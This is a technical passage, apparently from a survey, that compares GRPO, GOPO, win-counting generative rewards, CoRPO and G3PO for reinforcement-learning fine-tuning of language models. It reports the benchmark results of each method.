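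Converting rewards to ranks can lose useful information. Suppose one answer in a group of eight scores 1 and the other seven score very nearly 0. GRPO gives the top answer an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.38. GOPO gives the second-best answer 1.43, so training makes it more likely, although its score is barely higher than the worst answer's. This is a mistake if the distances between rewards are right. But if the reward model scored the top answer wrongly, GRPO gives almost all of its positive advantage to that answer, while GOPO spreads it over four answers.

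Wang, Zhu and colleagues propose a method that discards the reward model's margins and counts wins instead. It is designed for generative reward models, which are language models that write out a comparison of two answers before choosing one. Developers often use the probability of that choice as the reward, but after written reasoning these probabilities tend to collapse and become a poor measure of how much better an answer is. In one version of the method, the model compares each answer with the others in its group, and the answer's reward is 0.1 times the number it beats. In the other, the model compares each answer with a fixed set of answers from a reference policy, which the team calls anchors.

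If the comparisons among eight answers contain no cycles, the answers always have 0 to 7 wins, in equal steps. A difference in wins, though it has been described as a margin, is then only a difference in rank. After GRPO standardises these rewards, they are the same as GOPO's ranks apart from a constant factor. Wins against anchors can have unequal steps, because two answers tie if they beat the same number of anchors and lie far apart if many anchors fall between them. Counting wins against anchors therefore gives a rough estimate of the quantile in QRPO.

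A Llama model scored 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on choice probabilities, 38.7% when trained on wins within the group, 39.4% when trained on wins against anchors, and 41.3% when the reward model also voted eight times on each anchor comparison. This is good evidence that counting wins works better than using poorly calibrated probabilities. It does not show that ranks would beat accurate margins, and part of the gain may come from comparing each answer with several others instead of one.

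The team also varied the factor of 0.1. Performance was stable between 0.05 and 0.5 but declined above 1, which is surprising if GRPO removes every stretch. They suggest that large factors amplify noise. Another possible explanation is that some experiments added a reward of 1 for correct formatting, so a larger factor changed the balance between the two rewards, which standardising their sum can't undo.

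Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, provide a more direct comparison, because they trained a mathematics model with GRPO and GOPO on the same rewards. The figures are average accuracy on seven benchmarks:

| Reward | GRPO | GOPO |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is correct | 37.4% | 36.0% |
| Score from a model that judges the reasoning | 36.4% | 37.1% |

Ranks did slightly better with the learned score and slightly worse with the correctness check. This fits the idea that ranks are most useful when the distances are unreliable, but the differences are small and come from one training run per setting. Correct answers also tie with one another under the correctness check, and GOPO's original formula has no rule for ties. Pronesti and colleagues give tied answers their average rank in their own method.

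### Rewarding the best of a bad group

Standardised rewards and ranks are both relative to the group, so some answers get a positive advantage even when the whole group is bad. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found this happening while training a model to check solutions to programming and mathematics problems. The model rated two solutions, and its reward was 1 or 0.5 if it favoured the correct one and −1 or −2 if it did not.

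In one example, the model favoured the wrong solution and received a reward of −1. The average reward in its group was −1.125, so its advantage before standardisation was +0.125, and training made the mistake more likely. A group with seven rewards of −1 and one of −2 would have that average, and GRPO would then reinforce seven wrong answers out of eight. In a batch from early in training, 18% of the answers were wrong and had a positive advantage.

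Garg and colleagues change the number that GRPO subtracts from each reward:

baseline = the larger of the group's mean reward and the correctness threshold

With a threshold of 0, the answer in the example gets an advantage of −1. The guarantee holds under any increasing recoding as long as the threshold stays between the wrong and the correct categories. The coding still affects the size of each update and, once the group's mean exceeds the threshold, which correct answers get a positive advantage.

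The effect on accuracy was small. Models trained on programming averaged 65.5% on new programming problems, compared with 67.1% for GRPO, and 61.7% on mathematics, compared with 60.2% for GRPO. Models trained on mathematics scored 61.5% on mathematics, compared with 63.0% for GRPO, and 47.2% on programming, compared with 47.0% for GRPO. The validation sets had only 157 mathematics and 196 programming examples, so the better transfer to a new subject could be partly chance.

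Changing the rating scale made a larger difference. With the new baseline, a model that rated solutions from 0 to 10 averaged 37% on problems from its own subject, while one that used only −2, −1, 1 and 2 averaged 56%. Garg and colleagues attribute the gap to the weak signal from small amounts of partial credit. The finer scale did slightly better when the model needed only one success in 16 tries at each problem (85% against 83%), so it mainly made the model less consistent.

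Ranks make the problem worse, because the top-ranked answer in a GOPO group always gets an advantage of 2. Pronesti and colleagues' method, G3PO, therefore ranks answers by correctness first and uses the learned score only to order answers that are equally correct. In their example, a wrong answer with the highest learned score gets an advantage of 2 under GOPO and −0.4 under G3PO. Average accuracy in mathematics rose to 42.1% with G3PO, compared with 39.5% for the best weighted sum of the two rewards. Putting correctness first also avoids having to decide how much learned score is worth one correct answer. But if every answer in a group is wrong, G3PO ranks them by learned score alone, and the top-ranked one still gets an advantage of 2.
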